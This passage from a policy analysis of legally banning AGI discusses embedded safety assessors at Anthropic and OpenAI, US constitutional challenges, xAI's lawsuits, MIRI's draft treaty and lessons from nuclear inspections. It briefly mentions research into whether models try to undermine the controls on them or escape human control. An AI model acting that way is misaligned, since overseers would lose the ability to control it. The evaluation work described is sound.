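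This is an improvement on the earlier terms, under which Anthropic could have entirely blocked publication of *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes, 2026), though it made no redactions.

In its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (November 5, 2026), METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from the company's July models was low, but thought the models had plausibly crossed the company's own early-warning threshold. Outsiders with good access can therefore reach a different conclusion from the company about whether it has crossed a threshold, and a regulator would need them to be able to do so.

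The public can't easily check that conclusion. According to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR had found most informative, to avoid speeding up other developers. That is a sensible reason, particularly for anyone who wants to slow progress towards AGI. A law could require that the full report be sent to the regulator and a shorter version be published.

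OpenAI followed in November with four assessors: METR, Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* describes their work as independent evaluation of its models' alignment, safeguards and monitoring. The terms are more restrictive than Anthropic's. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project for which it accepts no payment. OpenAI approves the participating staff and decides whether to grant more access, but Transluce can report what it asked for and whether OpenAI refused. Transluce may not publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, and it says its access is not comparable to an employee's.

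Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) announces a longer project in which six people will work inside OpenAI for four months, studying whether models try to undermine the controls on them. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes Apollo's explanation of the limits on what it can publish. OpenAI can ask Apollo to remove confidential evidence, but not just because a finding is unfavorable. Apollo can't publish what employees tell it unless OpenAI formally confirms the information or Apollo establishes it independently. If OpenAI refuses to confirm something, Apollo can disclose the refusal.

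Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had promised employee-like access in September. Mowshowitz welcomes the program but thinks it falls short of that promise. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) quotes Sydney Von Arx, founder of the safety research group Nightingale, who objects that no assessor can read the company's internal Slack messages and that only two of the four seem able to talk to employees. If an employee OpenAI has not approved in advance contacts Apollo, Apollo must involve the company before any substantive conversation. OpenAI told NPR that assessors can ask to speak to other employees and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time.

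The rule on internal models is the most serious limit for a law against building AGI. The forbidden system might never leave the company, so an assessor could discover it and be unable to tell the public. Transluce will give its unredacted findings to a safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board, but that committee is not a government agency. Under a ban, an assessor would need a right and a duty to tell the regulator immediately.

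*Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* (Gyges, 2026) argues that Anthropic can take away any authority METR has, and that some METR staff are socially too close to people at AI companies to qualify as independent auditors. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) says there are no settled methods for measuring whether a model might try to escape human control. AI assessors therefore don't yet have an equivalent of the accounting standards used to check a company's books. This is a reason to publish more of the evidence, so that other researchers can develop the methods.

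Gyges' concern about independence is easier to address, and there is good experimental evidence on how. Duflo, Greenstone, Pande and Ryan studied pollution audits of 473 factories in the Indian state of Gujarat, where each factory normally chose and paid its own auditor. For a randomly selected group of factories, the researchers assigned auditors at random, paid them a fixed fee from a central fund and rechecked some of their readings. These auditors were 80% less likely to report falsely that a factory met the pollution limit, and the factories then polluted less. An AI law could have developers pay into a common fund for audits and let the regulator assign an auditor to each developer.

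### Do compliance programs change what companies do?

No inspector can watch every decision, so most laws also rely on companies to police themselves. Kimberly Krawiec, a law professor, argued in a 2003 article on "cosmetic compliance" that this gives companies a reason to set up compliance programs that only look effective. Prosecutors are more lenient towards companies with a program, but they can't easily tell whether it works. At the time, there was little evidence that codes of conduct and training reduced misconduct.

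The sociologist Lauren Edelman found a similar pattern in civil rights law, where employers responded to vague bans on discrimination by creating equal opportunity offices and complaint procedures. In a study of more than 1,000 federal court decisions from 1965 to 1999, she and her colleagues found that judges increasingly accepted these structures as evidence that a company had obeyed the law, often without asking whether the structures did any good. The companies had in effect helped define compliance. SB 53 carries the same risk, because a regulator may come to treat a detailed safety framework as proof of safety.

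Some compliance programs do work. Kalev, Dobbin and Kelly examined 708 American workplaces and found that diversity training for managers did little to increase the number of women and Black people in management, while making particular people responsible for the results did much more. Short and Toffel found that factories were more likely to keep promises to police their own pollution when regulators inspected them often. These findings suggest giving a safety officer at each AI developer the power to stop a training run, and inspecting often enough to see whether the officer uses it.

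OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, and Delaware's courts have held since *Caremark* (1996) that directors must make a good-faith effort to have a system for learning about serious legal violations. Directors also can't knowingly let the company break the law, even if the fine would be smaller than the profit, so a board that followed Becker's formula would violate its duty. In *Marchand v. Barnhill* (2019), the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit against the directors of Blue Bell, an ice cream company whose products had caused three deaths from listeria, because the board apparently had no system for monitoring food safety.

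These suits are hard to win, since shareholders must show bad faith and not just poor judgment. They usually seek compensation for the company's losses, so shareholders would have little to sue over if illegal work on AGI made a developer much richer and went unpunished.

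## Would American courts uphold a ban or a licence?

Most leading AI developers are American, and any that faced a ban would almost certainly challenge it in court. Congress can probably regulate AI development even when a company never sells the model. In *Gonzales v. Raich* (2005), the Supreme Court let Congress ban marijuana that people grew at home for their own use, because of its effect on the national market. The harder questions are whether a ban would violate someone's rights or give an agency too much power.

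No American court has ruled on a statute that bans AI development, because nobody has passed one, but people have begun asking judges to stop development. Public Citizen's *Coalition of Nonprofits Files Landmark Lawsuit to Stop Development of Advanced AI* (2026) reports that four nonprofits sued Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and a fifth developer on November 12, 2026, to halt work on advanced systems. CBS News' *Can states try to regulate AI technology?* (2026) reports that Florida's attorney general wants to stop OpenAI from developing its products until a court finds them safe. A statute would make a judge's decision easier, since Congress would already have decided that the danger justified stopping development.

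### Free speech

Developers would argue that training a model is speech protected by the First Amendment. If a law restricts speech because of its content, the government must show that the law is narrowly tailored to a compelling interest, and it usually loses. The test is easier to meet when a law restricts speech only as a side effect. The government then needs an important interest and a reasonable fit between the law and that interest, and it often wins.

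The best precedents for developers concern encryption. In the 1990s Daniel Bernstein, then a graduate student at Berkeley, needed a government licence to publish the source code of an encryption program online. A panel of the Ninth Circuit held in 1999 that the code was speech and the licensing rule was unconstitutional. That decision is not binding, because the court withdrew it to rehear the case, and the government relaxed its rules before the rehearing. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), the Sixth Circuit agreed that the First Amendment protects source code, but said courts should also consider what the code can do. A third appeals court used similar reasoning in 2001 to uphold an order against publishing DeCSS, a program that unlocks DVDs.

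*Governing AI R&D* (Mark and Scher, 2025) concludes that the First Amendment likely protects the algorithms used to train a model, which engineers write and discuss, but not its weights, which are instructions to a machine. On this view, a ban on a training run mostly restricts conduct rather than speech. A company could still publish its algorithm, teach it and campaign for its use, but could not run it on 100,000 chips.

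In *Moody v. NetChoice* (2024), the Supreme Court treated social media companies' choices about which posts to show as editorial judgments. *Why the First Amendment Protects Artificial Intelligence* (Barthold, 2026) argues that AI developers make similar judgments when they pick training data and set guardrails. *The First Amendment Argument Anthropic Didn't Make* (Özden, 2026) argues that Anthropic expresses values in building its Claude models, so the Pentagon could not force it to build different ones.

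These arguments are strongest when the government wants to control the opinions a model expresses, whereas a compute limit applies regardless of the model's output. Developers could reply that the government can also suppress speech by restricting the materials needed for it. In *Minneapolis Star* (1983), the Supreme Court struck down a special tax on the paper and ink used by newspapers. But Minnesota only wanted revenue, which it could have raised in other ways.

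The government's best recent precedent is *TikTok v. Garland* (2025). The Supreme Court unanimously upheld a law requiring TikTok's Chinese owner to sell TikTok or lose access to the American market, even though about 170 million Americans used the app. The court assumed that the law burdened speech, applied the more lenient test, and deferred to Congress's national security judgment. A ban on large training runs would probably survive for similar reasons.

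A ban on publishing AGI research would be much less likely to survive in court. Courts presume that any order forbidding publication in advance is unconstitutional. When the government tried to stop newspapers from printing the Pentagon Papers in 1971, Justice Potter Stewart wrote that it had to show "direct, immediate, and irreparable damage" to the country. The government met that standard in *United States v. The Progressive* (1979), in which a federal judge blocked a magazine article on how a hydrogen bomb works, but it dropped the case after another newspaper published similar information. Mark and Scher doubt that a speculative risk would be enough. The risk in *The Progressive* was less speculative because the judge already knew what a hydrogen bomb could do.

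If a court thought a licensing law restricted speech, it would expect the law to set clear standards, require a prompt decision, give applicants access to a judge, and make the government prove that a refusal was justified. Courts relax some of these requirements when a licence does not depend on content, which should include a licence based on compute. A licence that depends on whether a model will write instructions for a bioweapon might not qualify, but it could still be upheld. In *Holder v. Humanitarian Law Project* (2010), the Supreme Court let Congress ban even training terrorist groups to use the law peacefully, without proof that an attack was imminent.

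### Vagueness

A criminal law is void if ordinary people can't tell what it forbids, or if it leaves police and prosecutors to decide. The Supreme Court explained in *Hoffman Estates v. Flipside* (1982) that it tolerates more vagueness in civil laws because the penalties are less severe. It is also more lenient with business regulation, since a company can study the law beforehand and ask officials what it means. The superintelligence bill carries a maximum sentence of 20 years, so courts will demand a clearer definition of "human cognitive performance" than they would if the penalty were a fine.

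In *Johnson v. United States* (2015), the Supreme Court struck down a clause that lengthened sentences for people with earlier convictions for crimes involving a "serious potential risk of physical injury". The clause required judges to imagine a typical version of each crime and guess how risky it was. The court said it did not doubt the constitutionality of most laws that ask juries to judge the risk of something a person actually did. This distinction makes outcome definitions harder to defend, because a jury asked whether a system could destroy humanity would also be estimating the risk of an imagined event. A definition based on how a model performed on real tasks would be easier to defend.

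The government can cite antitrust law to answer a vagueness challenge. In *Nash v. United States* (1913), the Supreme Court upheld criminal penalties for unreasonable restraints of trade, even though a jury decides what is unreasonable. Requiring prosecutors to prove knowledge also helps, as the court noted when it upheld the drug analogue law in *McFadden*. Vagueness is probably the most serious threat to the superintelligence bill's prison terms, but it is a weak objection to a law that bans unlicensed training above 10^26 operations and specifies how to count them.

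### Agency power

The major questions doctrine requires an agency to show clear permission from Congress before it decides an issue of great economic or political importance. In *West Virginia v. EPA* (2022), the Supreme Court ruled that the Environmental Protection Agency's power to choose the "best system of emission reduction" did not allow it to shift the country's electricity generation away from coal. Mark and Scher think AI licensing would certainly count as a major question and that no existing agency has the authority for it. The doctrine is therefore a serious threat to any president's attempt to license AI under an existing law, but a new statute can satisfy it by stating plainly that the regulator may stop training runs.

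*Loper Bright v. Raimondo* (2024) ended the practice of deferring to an agency's reasonable reading of an unclear statute. If a law banned "advanced AI" without defining it, a judge would choose the best reading, even if the regulator disagreed. But the Court also accepted that Congress may expressly give an agency the power to define a term. If Congress wants the regulator to be able to lower its own threshold, the statute should therefore say so. Otherwise the regulator could lose in court, as the ATF did over bump stocks in *Garland v. Cargill*.

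Congress also can't hand over its power to legislate. It must give the agency an "intelligible principle" to follow, which is an easy test to pass. The Supreme Court has not struck down a federal law on this ground since 1935, and in 2025 it rejected a challenge to the fund that subsidizes rural phone and internet service. The closest precedent for AI is *Touby v. United States* (1991), in which the court unanimously let the attorney general temporarily ban drugs, even though people could then go to prison for making them. Congress had listed the factors to consider and required a finding of imminent danger. Several justices want a stricter test, so an AI law should be at least as specific as the drug law.

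Slow procedures may do more damage than these doctrines. According to Mark and Scher, White House review of a significant proposed rule can take 90 days, public comment usually takes another 30 to 60, and review of the final rule can take 90 more. Together these can take 240 days, not counting the time to write the rule and answer the comments. At the rate Epoch AI estimated, a compute threshold would lose half its strength in that time. Approval to collect new information from companies can take a further 208 days. Agencies can skip public comment for "good cause", but courts read that exception narrowly. Mark and Scher recommend that Congress exempt AI rules from White House review and public comment. Congress could also write the statute so that the threshold falls on a set schedule unless the regulator stops it.

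### Would the government have to pay for a model it destroyed?

The Fifth Amendment requires compensation when the government takes private property for public use. If the government seizes property for itself, it almost always owes the owner money. In *Horne v. Department of Agriculture* (2015), the Supreme Court applied this rule even to raisins that farmers had to hand over under a price support program. If a law only limits what owners may do with their property, courts decide whether compensation is due by weighing the law's economic effect, the owner's reasonable expectations when investing, and the nature of the government's action.

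Courts have let governments destroy or ban dangerous things without compensating the owners. In *Miller v. Schoene* (1928), the Supreme Court required no payment for cedar trees that Virginia had ordered landowners to cut down because they carried a disease fatal to nearby apple orchards. Maryland's 2018 ban on bump stocks required owners to get rid of them. In 2020, a federal appeals court rejected owners' claim that the state owed them compensation, partly because the state had not taken the devices for itself or given them to anyone else.

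A developer that built a forbidden model after the ban would have almost no claim, but one that had spent billions on a lawful model before the ban would have a reasonable one, especially if the government kept the weights for its own research. Even then, the usual remedy is money, so the claim would not let the developer keep its model. The main risk to the government is the cost of compensation, which would be highest if Congress ordered companies to hand over chips they had bought legally.

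### xAI's lawsuits

Elon Musk's company xAI has brought the most important challenges to state AI laws so far, and they show how companies might attack a ban. One concerns a California law, AB 2013, that requires developers to publish summaries of their training data. Sokhansanj (2026), in *xAI’s Challenge to California’s AI Training Data Transparency Law (AB2013)*, explains that xAI says the law takes its trade secrets and forces it to speak. A federal judge refused to block the law while the case continues. The Ninth Circuit heard xAI's appeal on November 18, 2026 and had not published a decision ten days later, according to Popular AI (2026), in *Can California force AI companies to reveal their training data?*

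The decision could also affect SB 53's disclosure rules. Sokhansanj and Arnold warn in *First Amendment Questions for AI Transparency Laws* (2026) that such rules may violate the First Amendment. A mild law that makes a company write about its models could therefore face a more direct speech challenge than a strict law that limits its computing.

xAI also sued Minnesota over a ban on AI that makes realistic nude images of people from ordinary photos, with penalties of $500,000 per violation. The Justice Department supported xAI, as Constantin (2026), in *DOJ backs xAI in fight over Minnesota nudify ban*, reports. On September 4 a federal judge refused to suspend the law, mainly because xAI had waited nearly three months to sue and had not shown irreparable harm. AI Challenge Watch's *X.AI LLC v. Ellison* notes that the judge did not discuss whether the ban was constitutional. xAI has appealed.

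A developer facing an AGI ban would sue within three months and ask a judge to suspend the law. If the judge agreed, the developer could keep training until the appeals ended. Since *Trump v. CASA* (2025), such an order generally protects only those who sue, but there are so few frontier developers that all of them could sue.

### Federal attempts to override state laws

A company can get much of what it wants without a ruling, as xAI did in Colorado. xAI sued over the state's AI discrimination law in April 2026, and the Justice Department joined the suit two weeks later, its first intervention against a state AI law, according to Axios' *Justice Department joins xAI challenge to Colorado AI law* (2026). Colorado agreed not to enforce the law against xAI for the time being. In May, before any court had ruled, Governor Jared Polis signed a weaker replacement based mainly on giving people notice.

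The lawsuit was part of a longer campaign against state AI laws. In 2025 the House passed a budget bill that would have stopped states from enforcing their AI laws for ten years. The Senate removed that provision on July 1 by 99 votes to 1. Hung (2026) argues in *State Autonomy in AI Governance* that the provision strained constitutional limits because it excluded the states without replacing their oversight with federal oversight. Congress can override state law by regulating companies or by giving them a federal right to be free from state rules, but under *Murphy v. NCAA* (2018) it can't forbid state legislatures to pass laws.

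President Trump then tried to act without Congress. An executive order in December 2025 created a Justice Department task force to sue states over their AI laws, and withheld some broadband funding from states with "onerous" laws. In July 2026 the Federal Trade Commission proposed a policy statement under which federal law would override state laws like Colorado's where the two conflict. The Electronic Privacy Information Center, an advocacy group, says neither the president nor the commission can cancel state laws, according to Broadband Breakfast's *Privacy Group EPIC Contends No President or Agency Can Erase State AI* (2026). That is largely right about the president, who can ask a court to strike down a state law but can't repeal it by order.

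A June draft House bill from Obernolte and Trahan would have barred state laws "targeting the development of AI models" for three years, according to Law360's *Draft House Bill Aims To Set Federal AI Regulatory Standard*. That draft would have blocked a state ban on AGI, but Trahan's revised FRONTIER Act would allow one. As of early December, no federal statute overrides state AI laws in general, and the incoming Democratic House makes a broad override less likely.

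A state that banned AGI would still face the argument that it was interfering with interstate commerce, one of the grounds the Justice Department gave its task force for challenging state laws. In *National Pork Producers Council v. Ross* (2023), the Supreme Court let California ban the sale of pork from tightly confined pigs, even though most of the pigs lived in other states. California could probably ban training in data centers within the state and the sale of forbidden models to Californians, but it could not stop a company from training in Texas.

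### Drafting a ban that courts would accept

Congress can make a ban easier to defend in court, but many of the ways to do this would also help developers find loopholes.

| Drafting choice | Challenge it helps to defeat | Gap it leaves |
|---|---|---|
| Ban training runs, and leave publication alone | Free speech | Published methods let others reach the same ability with less compute |
| Define the crime by a number | Vagueness | A developer can train just below it |
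| Require proof that the defendant knew what the model could do | Vagueness | A developer gains by not testing |
| Make the government justify each refusal of a licence | Free speech | The regulator may have to approve a model that nobody understands |
| List the grounds on which the regulator may change a threshold | Agency power | The list may not cover a new technique |
| Exempt models built before the ban | Property | Developers hurry to finish models while Congress debates |

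The conflict over vagueness is the easiest to reduce. Congress could reserve prison for people who train above a fixed limit without a licence, lie to the regulator or defy a written order to stop. The regulator could issue such an order under a broader standard, for example when a project below the limit appears likely to produce a forbidden system. A developer that continued after receiving the order could hardly claim it lacked notice that the law covered its project.

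The developer would be entitled to a hearing, normally before losing a licence it already held. In an emergency the government can act first and hold the hearing afterwards, as the Supreme Court allowed in 1908 when Chicago wanted to destroy spoiled poultry. A judge might be less willing to accept a regulator's word that a model is dangerous than a health inspector's word that food is spoiled, so the regulator would need test results to show the court.

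The burden of proof is harder to settle. Safety advocates want developers to prove that a model is safe, but a court that considered the licence a restriction on speech would expect the government to prove that the model is dangerous. Congress has its best chance of leaving the burden on the developer if it bases the licence on compute and keeps the opinions in a model's output out of the decision.

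Congress could also shorten the litigation. The TikTok law sent all challenges directly to one appeals court, and the Supreme Court decided the case less than nine months after President Biden signed the law. An AGI law could do the same. It could also put its main prohibitions in separate sections, so that a court could strike down a limit on publishing research but leave the limit on training in force.

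## Can a ban hold when developers and governments can act abroad?

An American ban would apply mainly in the United States. A developer could move its researchers to another country, rent chips there, or have a foreign subsidiary do the forbidden work. Even if every American company obeyed, a foreign one could build AGI.

Technology companies have moved work abroad for legal reasons before. In 1999, when the United States restricted exports of strong encryption, the American company RSA opened a subsidiary in Australia and hired two Australian programmers to write the software there. It did this so it could supply foreign customers without exporting anything. An AI developer would need far more equipment than RSA did, but some of it may already be abroad. In 2025 OpenAI announced plans for data centers in the United Arab Emirates and Norway.

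A company that moves abroad may still be partly subject to its home government. Manus, an AI startup founded in China, moved its headquarters to Singapore in 2025. After Meta agreed to buy it that December, China's commerce ministry began examining whether the deal complied with Chinese export law.

### What national law can reach

American courts presume that a federal law applies only inside the country unless Congress clearly says otherwise. In 1991 the Supreme Court relied on this presumption when it held that a ban on job discrimination did not protect an American who worked for an American oil company in Saudi Arabia. Congress extended the law to cover such workers later that year. A ban on AGI should therefore state that it covers American citizens and companies wherever they work, along with any foreign company they control.

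Some weapons laws already cover what Americans do abroad. Americans generally need the government's permission to help produce plutonium or enriched uranium in another country, and prosecutors can charge an American who makes a chemical weapon anywhere in the world. The 2022 chip rules also required Americans to get a licence before helping certain Chinese factories make advanced chips. Within days ASML, a Dutch company that makes essential chipmaking machines, told its American staff to stop serving customers in China.

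Rules on citizens have a limited reach, because many researchers at American AI companies are citizens of other countries and could go home. Export law partly deals with this. If a company shares controlled technology with a foreign employee, even in an office in California, the law can treat that as an export to the employee's country and require a licence. But employees would still know whatever they learned before the licence requirement existed.

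Tax law offers a way to deal with companies that move only on paper. Since 2004, if an American company puts itself under a new foreign parent and its old shareholders own at least 80% of that parent, the tax code generally treats the parent as American. An AI law could likewise treat such a parent as American.

Chips are easier to control than people because few companies make the best ones. The United States also claims power over chips that foreign factories make with American technology, and in 2020 it used this power to stop the Taiwanese manufacturer TSMC from making chips for Huawei. Smugglers still get chips through. The Center for AI Safety Action Fund, an advocacy group, cites an estimate that 140,000 advanced chips went to China illicitly in 2024. A developer that had them all could do a training run of 10^26 operations in about three weeks.

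A government can also bar a developer from selling to its people. The EU's AI Act applies to any company that puts a model on the European market, wherever the company is based. Losing a market matters less to a developer that wants AGI for internal use, and closing a market also harms the country that does it. Tech Policy Press' *How the US and China Can Step Back From the Battle* cites an analyst's finding that Chinese open models account for more than a third of business use on OpenRouter, a service that gives developers access to many models. A ban on those models would disrupt the American companies that rely on them.

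### The MIRI draft agreement

These laws can apply to a company when it operates abroad, but they can't make another government stop its own developers. The most complete proposal for doing that is *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, which researchers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) released in 2025. MIRI is a California nonprofit whose leaders wrote *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*. IASEAI, an international association for safe and ethical AI, published the paper in July 2026. The proposed agreement is mainly about superintelligence, but it aims to halt progress before anyone builds an AGI that could automate AI research.

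MIRI estimates that if the United States paused alone, the leading Chinese developer would catch up in about six months. If China paused too, the next country might take a couple of years to catch up. The draft therefore has the United States and China lead a coalition that tries to include every country. A technical body would do the daily work, and either government could veto its decisions.

| Activity | Rule in the MIRI draft |
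|---|---|
| Training with up to 10^22 operations | No approval needed |
| Training with 10^22 to 10^24 operations | American and Chinese inspectors must both approve it in writing, and it may use only techniques on an approved list |
| Training with more than 10^24 operations | Banned |
| Further training of a model from before the agreement, above 10^23 operations | Banned |
| Owning a group of chips more powerful than 16 of Nvidia's H100s | Allowed only in a declared, monitored facility |

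The limit on chips helps enforce the limit on training. At realistic efficiency, sixteen H100s perform about 1.6 × 10^16 operations a second, so they would take about a week to reach 10^22 operations and two years to reach 10^24. Someone with an unmonitored group of chips could therefore do a small training run in secret, but a forbidden one would be very slow. Sixteen H100s cost about $500,000 in 2025, so few hobbyists would exceed the chip limit.

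Each country in the agreement would have 120 days to find and register every group of chips above the limit. MIRI expects data centers with 10,000 chips to be fairly easy to find and groups of fewer than 100 to be quite difficult. Inspectors would also track new chips from the factory. Members could not normally sell AI chips to countries outside the agreement, which would give those countries a reason to join.

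Inside the monitored facilities, inspectors could use cameras, measure electricity use and rerun some of the declared work to check that the owner had described it honestly. They could also require slow cables between chips. With 2025 methods, training needs much faster connections than answering questions does, so a company could keep running an existing model but would find it hard to train a new one. If inspectors could not tell what the chips were doing, the owner would have to switch them off.

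Research is harder to monitor than chips. The draft bans work that would make general-purpose AI much more capable or much cheaper to train, but allows work on specific uses such as medical diagnosis. Inspectors would interview researchers and place auditors in some organizations, and member countries would offer whistleblowers asylum. MIRI thinks this monitoring is feasible because the top AI companies employ only about 5,000 researchers.

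Enforcement would start with diplomacy and sanctions. As a last resort, a member could sabotage or bomb a data center to stop a superintelligence project, even in a country that had never joined. To leave, a country would have to give a year's notice and surrender or disable its larger groups of chips.

The rule on surprise inspections looks like a serious mistake. The Executive Council, whose first members are the United States and China, must approve each one unanimously, so either country could block an inspection of its own suspicious building. Under the Chemical Weapons Convention, an inspection goes ahead unless three-quarters of the council votes to stop it.

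### Could a developer get round the agreement?

The draft closes several gaps in national laws. Anyone who trains above the limits without permission is presumed to be trying to build superintelligence, so claiming a peaceful purpose would not exempt a developer. Using less precise arithmetic would not lower the official count of operations. Chips in separate buildings would count as one group if fast cables connected them or they worked on the same task. Owners could not split up or move their chips to avoid monitoring.

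It also covers projects that cross borders, since members must stop people from funding, hosting, supervising or teaching forbidden research. MIRI's commentary gives the example of a company in one country whose employee in a second country operates chips in a third. All three governments would have to stop the project. RSA's Australian plan would fail under such a rule if Australia had joined.

The draft's limits apply to "any training run" and seem to count each run separately, so a developer could train the same model in many runs, each just under 10^22 operations, and arguably never need approval. The technical body may also allow runs above 10^24 operations for safe uses such as self-driving cars, which gives developers a reason to describe a general model as a specialized one. Counting all of a model's training together would fix the first problem, and testing the finished model would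 help with the second.

The head of the technical body could respond to a new workaround by changing the limits immediately for 30 days, after which both governments would have to agree to keep the change. American agencies normally take far longer to change a rule.

The ban on research matters because better training methods weaken any compute limit. MIRI estimates that without the ban, the smallest group of chips inspectors would have to watch would shrink to a third of its size every year, and they would eventually have to watch home computers. MIRI concedes that even with the ban, a few people working on a completely different kind of AI might need only ordinary computers, which would make them hard to detect. In the talk *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?*, Scher (2025), who co-wrote the draft, also acknowledges that inspectors would have trouble telling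 harmless AI work from dangerous work.

The draft also assumes that existing models cannot contribute much to building superintelligence, as seemed true in August 2025, so it leaves people free to use them. METR's review of Anthropic's models, described earlier, suggests that this assumption may be out of date. If existing models can do AI research, inspectors would have to monitor how people use them as well as how companies train new ones. MIRI says this would be more invasive and might be impossible.

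### Trading chips for a slower pace

*How to Make an AI Deal With China*, from the think tank Institute for Law and AI (LawAI), proposes a narrower deal. Both countries would ban recursive self-improvement, meaning the use of AI to automate AI development, and in return the United States would give China equal access to the world's supply of chips. The proposal appeared shortly after the heads of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI called for slower development in September 2026.

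LawAI argues that as long as American export controls keep China short of chips, China's best chance of catching up is to find better algorithms, possibly through automated research. If China accepted the ban while the controls stayed in place, it would give up that chance and still be short of chips, so LawAI concludes that China would be better off with no deal. LawAI proposes that the United States keep the controls for now as leverage, but lift them as part of a deal. As precedent, it cites Cold War agreements in which the United States and the Soviet Union accepted roughly equal numbers of nuclear weapons.

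LawAI probably overstates this. The ban would also bind American companies, which have more chips than Chinese ones for automated researchers to run experiments on. If automation most helps the side with more chips, China could gain from a ban even without buying more.

China may also value the chips less than LawAI assumes. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) argues that export controls are hard to enforce and that progress depends less and less on raw computing power. Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said in November that Chinese companies had ordered few Nvidia H200s, according to AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026). But equal access would presumably include better chips than the H200.

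The bigger problem is that if either side broke the deal, the United States could not take the chips back, and China would be better equipped to build the forbidden system than before the deal. Cheating would also be hard to spot, because the same chips can run a coding assistant or an automated researcher. A safer version of the deal would deliver the chips gradually, to data centers that inspectors could enter.

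### What nuclear inspectors caught and missed

MIRI modeled parts of its draft on the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which took effect in 1970 and has 191 members. Most members have promised not to acquire nuclear weapons. But they may take the hardest steps in making a bomb, enriching uranium and separating plutonium, if they do so for peaceful purposes and accept inspections. A country can therefore come very close to having a bomb while obeying the treaty. Japan owns about 44 tonnes of separated plutonium, enough for more than 5,000 bombs at 8 kilograms each, although most of it is in Britain and France.

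A country's breakout time is how long it would need to finish a nuclear bomb. A 2015 agreement aimed to keep Iran's breakout time at a year or more. For AI it could be much shorter, because a country that expelled inspectors from a large data center could finish a forbidden training run within weeks. MIRI admits that leaving chips in existence makes breakout faster, and mentions that the United States and China could install switches to shut down each other's chips.

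Inspectors from the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) regularly visited Iraq's declared nuclear sites in the 1980s and reported no violation. After the 1991 Gulf War, inspectors with much broader powers found a large secret weapons program, part of it at a site the IAEA had been visiting. The IAEA responded in 1997 with a stronger inspection agreement that covers undeclared places, but countries can choose whether to sign it.

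Iraq also shows the danger of acting on bad intelligence. By March 2003 inspectors had found no evidence that Iraq had restarted its nuclear program. The United States invaded anyway, and its own investigators later concluded that the program had ended in 1991. MIRI's draft would allow an attack based on "credible evidence" of a superintelligence project, and governments could make the same mistake about a data center.

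Inspectors were right to doubt North Korea's account of its plutonium, but this made little difference. North Korea said in 1992 that it had separated plutonium once. Samples suggested that it had done so several times, and American satellite images showed what looked like hidden waste sites. When the IAEA asked to see the sites, North Korea refused and gave the three months' notice that the NPT requires for leaving. It suspended its withdrawal one day before the notice period ended. In January 2003 it announced that it was leaving, and argued that it had to give only one more day's notice. It tested a bomb in 2006, and UN sanctions have not made it give up its weapons.

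Iran's nuclear inspection agreement originally required it to declare a new plant only 180 days before bringing in nuclear material. Because of this gap, when an opposition group revealed in 2002 that Iran was secretly building an enrichment plant at Natanz, Iran could argue that it was not yet late in declaring it. Iran had clearly broken other rules, for example by not reporting uranium it had imported from China. It then agreed to declare new plants as soon as it decided to build them, but went back on this in 2007. Two years later, the United States, Britain and France revealed another hidden plant, at Fordow.

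Inspections worked better under the 2015 nuclear agreement, and the IAEA confirmed that Iran was keeping to the agreement's main limits. The United States withdrew in 2018, and Iran began to exceed the limits a year later. Inspectors' measurements showed that by June 2025 Iran had more than 400 kilograms of uranium enriched to 60%, enough for about ten bombs if enriched further. Israel and the United States bombed Iran's nuclear sites that month, and the inspectors lost access to the uranium.

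An AI treaty would have some of the same strengths and weaknesses as the nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty (NPT). Inspectors would probably monitor declared data centers well but struggle to find small secret ones without help from spies or whistleblowers. A training run leaves no radioactive dust to sample, though a big one uses a lot of electricity. The NPT has probably kept the number of nuclear powers down, but India, Israel and Pakistan built weapons without joining it. That record is fairly good for nuclear weapons, but it would not be good enough for AI if a single superintelligence could kill everyone, as MIRI believes.

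### Objections to a treaty

The most common objection to a ban is that the United States would give up its lead. Bessent argues that this lead is the best defense against dangerous Chinese models, which he says people are already using in cyberattacks. MIRI accepts that its agreement would end the US lead, but replies that nobody knows how to control a superintelligence, so the winner of the race would be in as much danger as the loser. People who expect superintelligence to be a powerful tool that its owner can control have little reason to accept this reply. MIRI answers that many experts put the chance of human extinction from AI at around 10%, a risk no other industry would be allowed to take.

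Critics also doubt that anyone could verify a ban. Besides inspectors, MIRI would rely on the United States and China continuing to spy on each other, and on the chance that one of the many people in a large secret project would talk. This is reasonable for projects that need thousands of chips, but much less convincing for research by a small team.

A third concern is how much power the agreement would give governments. The American and Chinese governments could amend it without any other member's consent, while other countries would have to accept the possibility of an attack on their territory. Governments could also misuse the power to track researchers and monitor computing. MIRI argues that the alternative is worse, because one to ten people might control the first superintelligence. Even so, many countries would probably want a vote before they joined.

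The agreement would face legal obstacles in the United States too. Two-thirds of the Senate must approve a treaty. The Supreme Court also held in *Reid v. Covert* (1957) that a treaty can't override constitutional rights, so the draft's limits on publishing and teaching AI research would be as vulnerable in court as similar limits in a domestic ban.

### Where the United States and China stand

The US and Chinese governments have begun to discuss AI regularly, but neither has agreed to slow its development. At a summit in Beijing in May 2026, they decided to start new safety talks. *Renewed US-China AI dialogue serves US security interests* (Chow, 2026) reports that former American officials saw the talks as a way to learn about China's progress and weaknesses. The first session took place in September as part of trade negotiations, according to *China, US hold first dialogue on AI* (Global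 Times, 2026).

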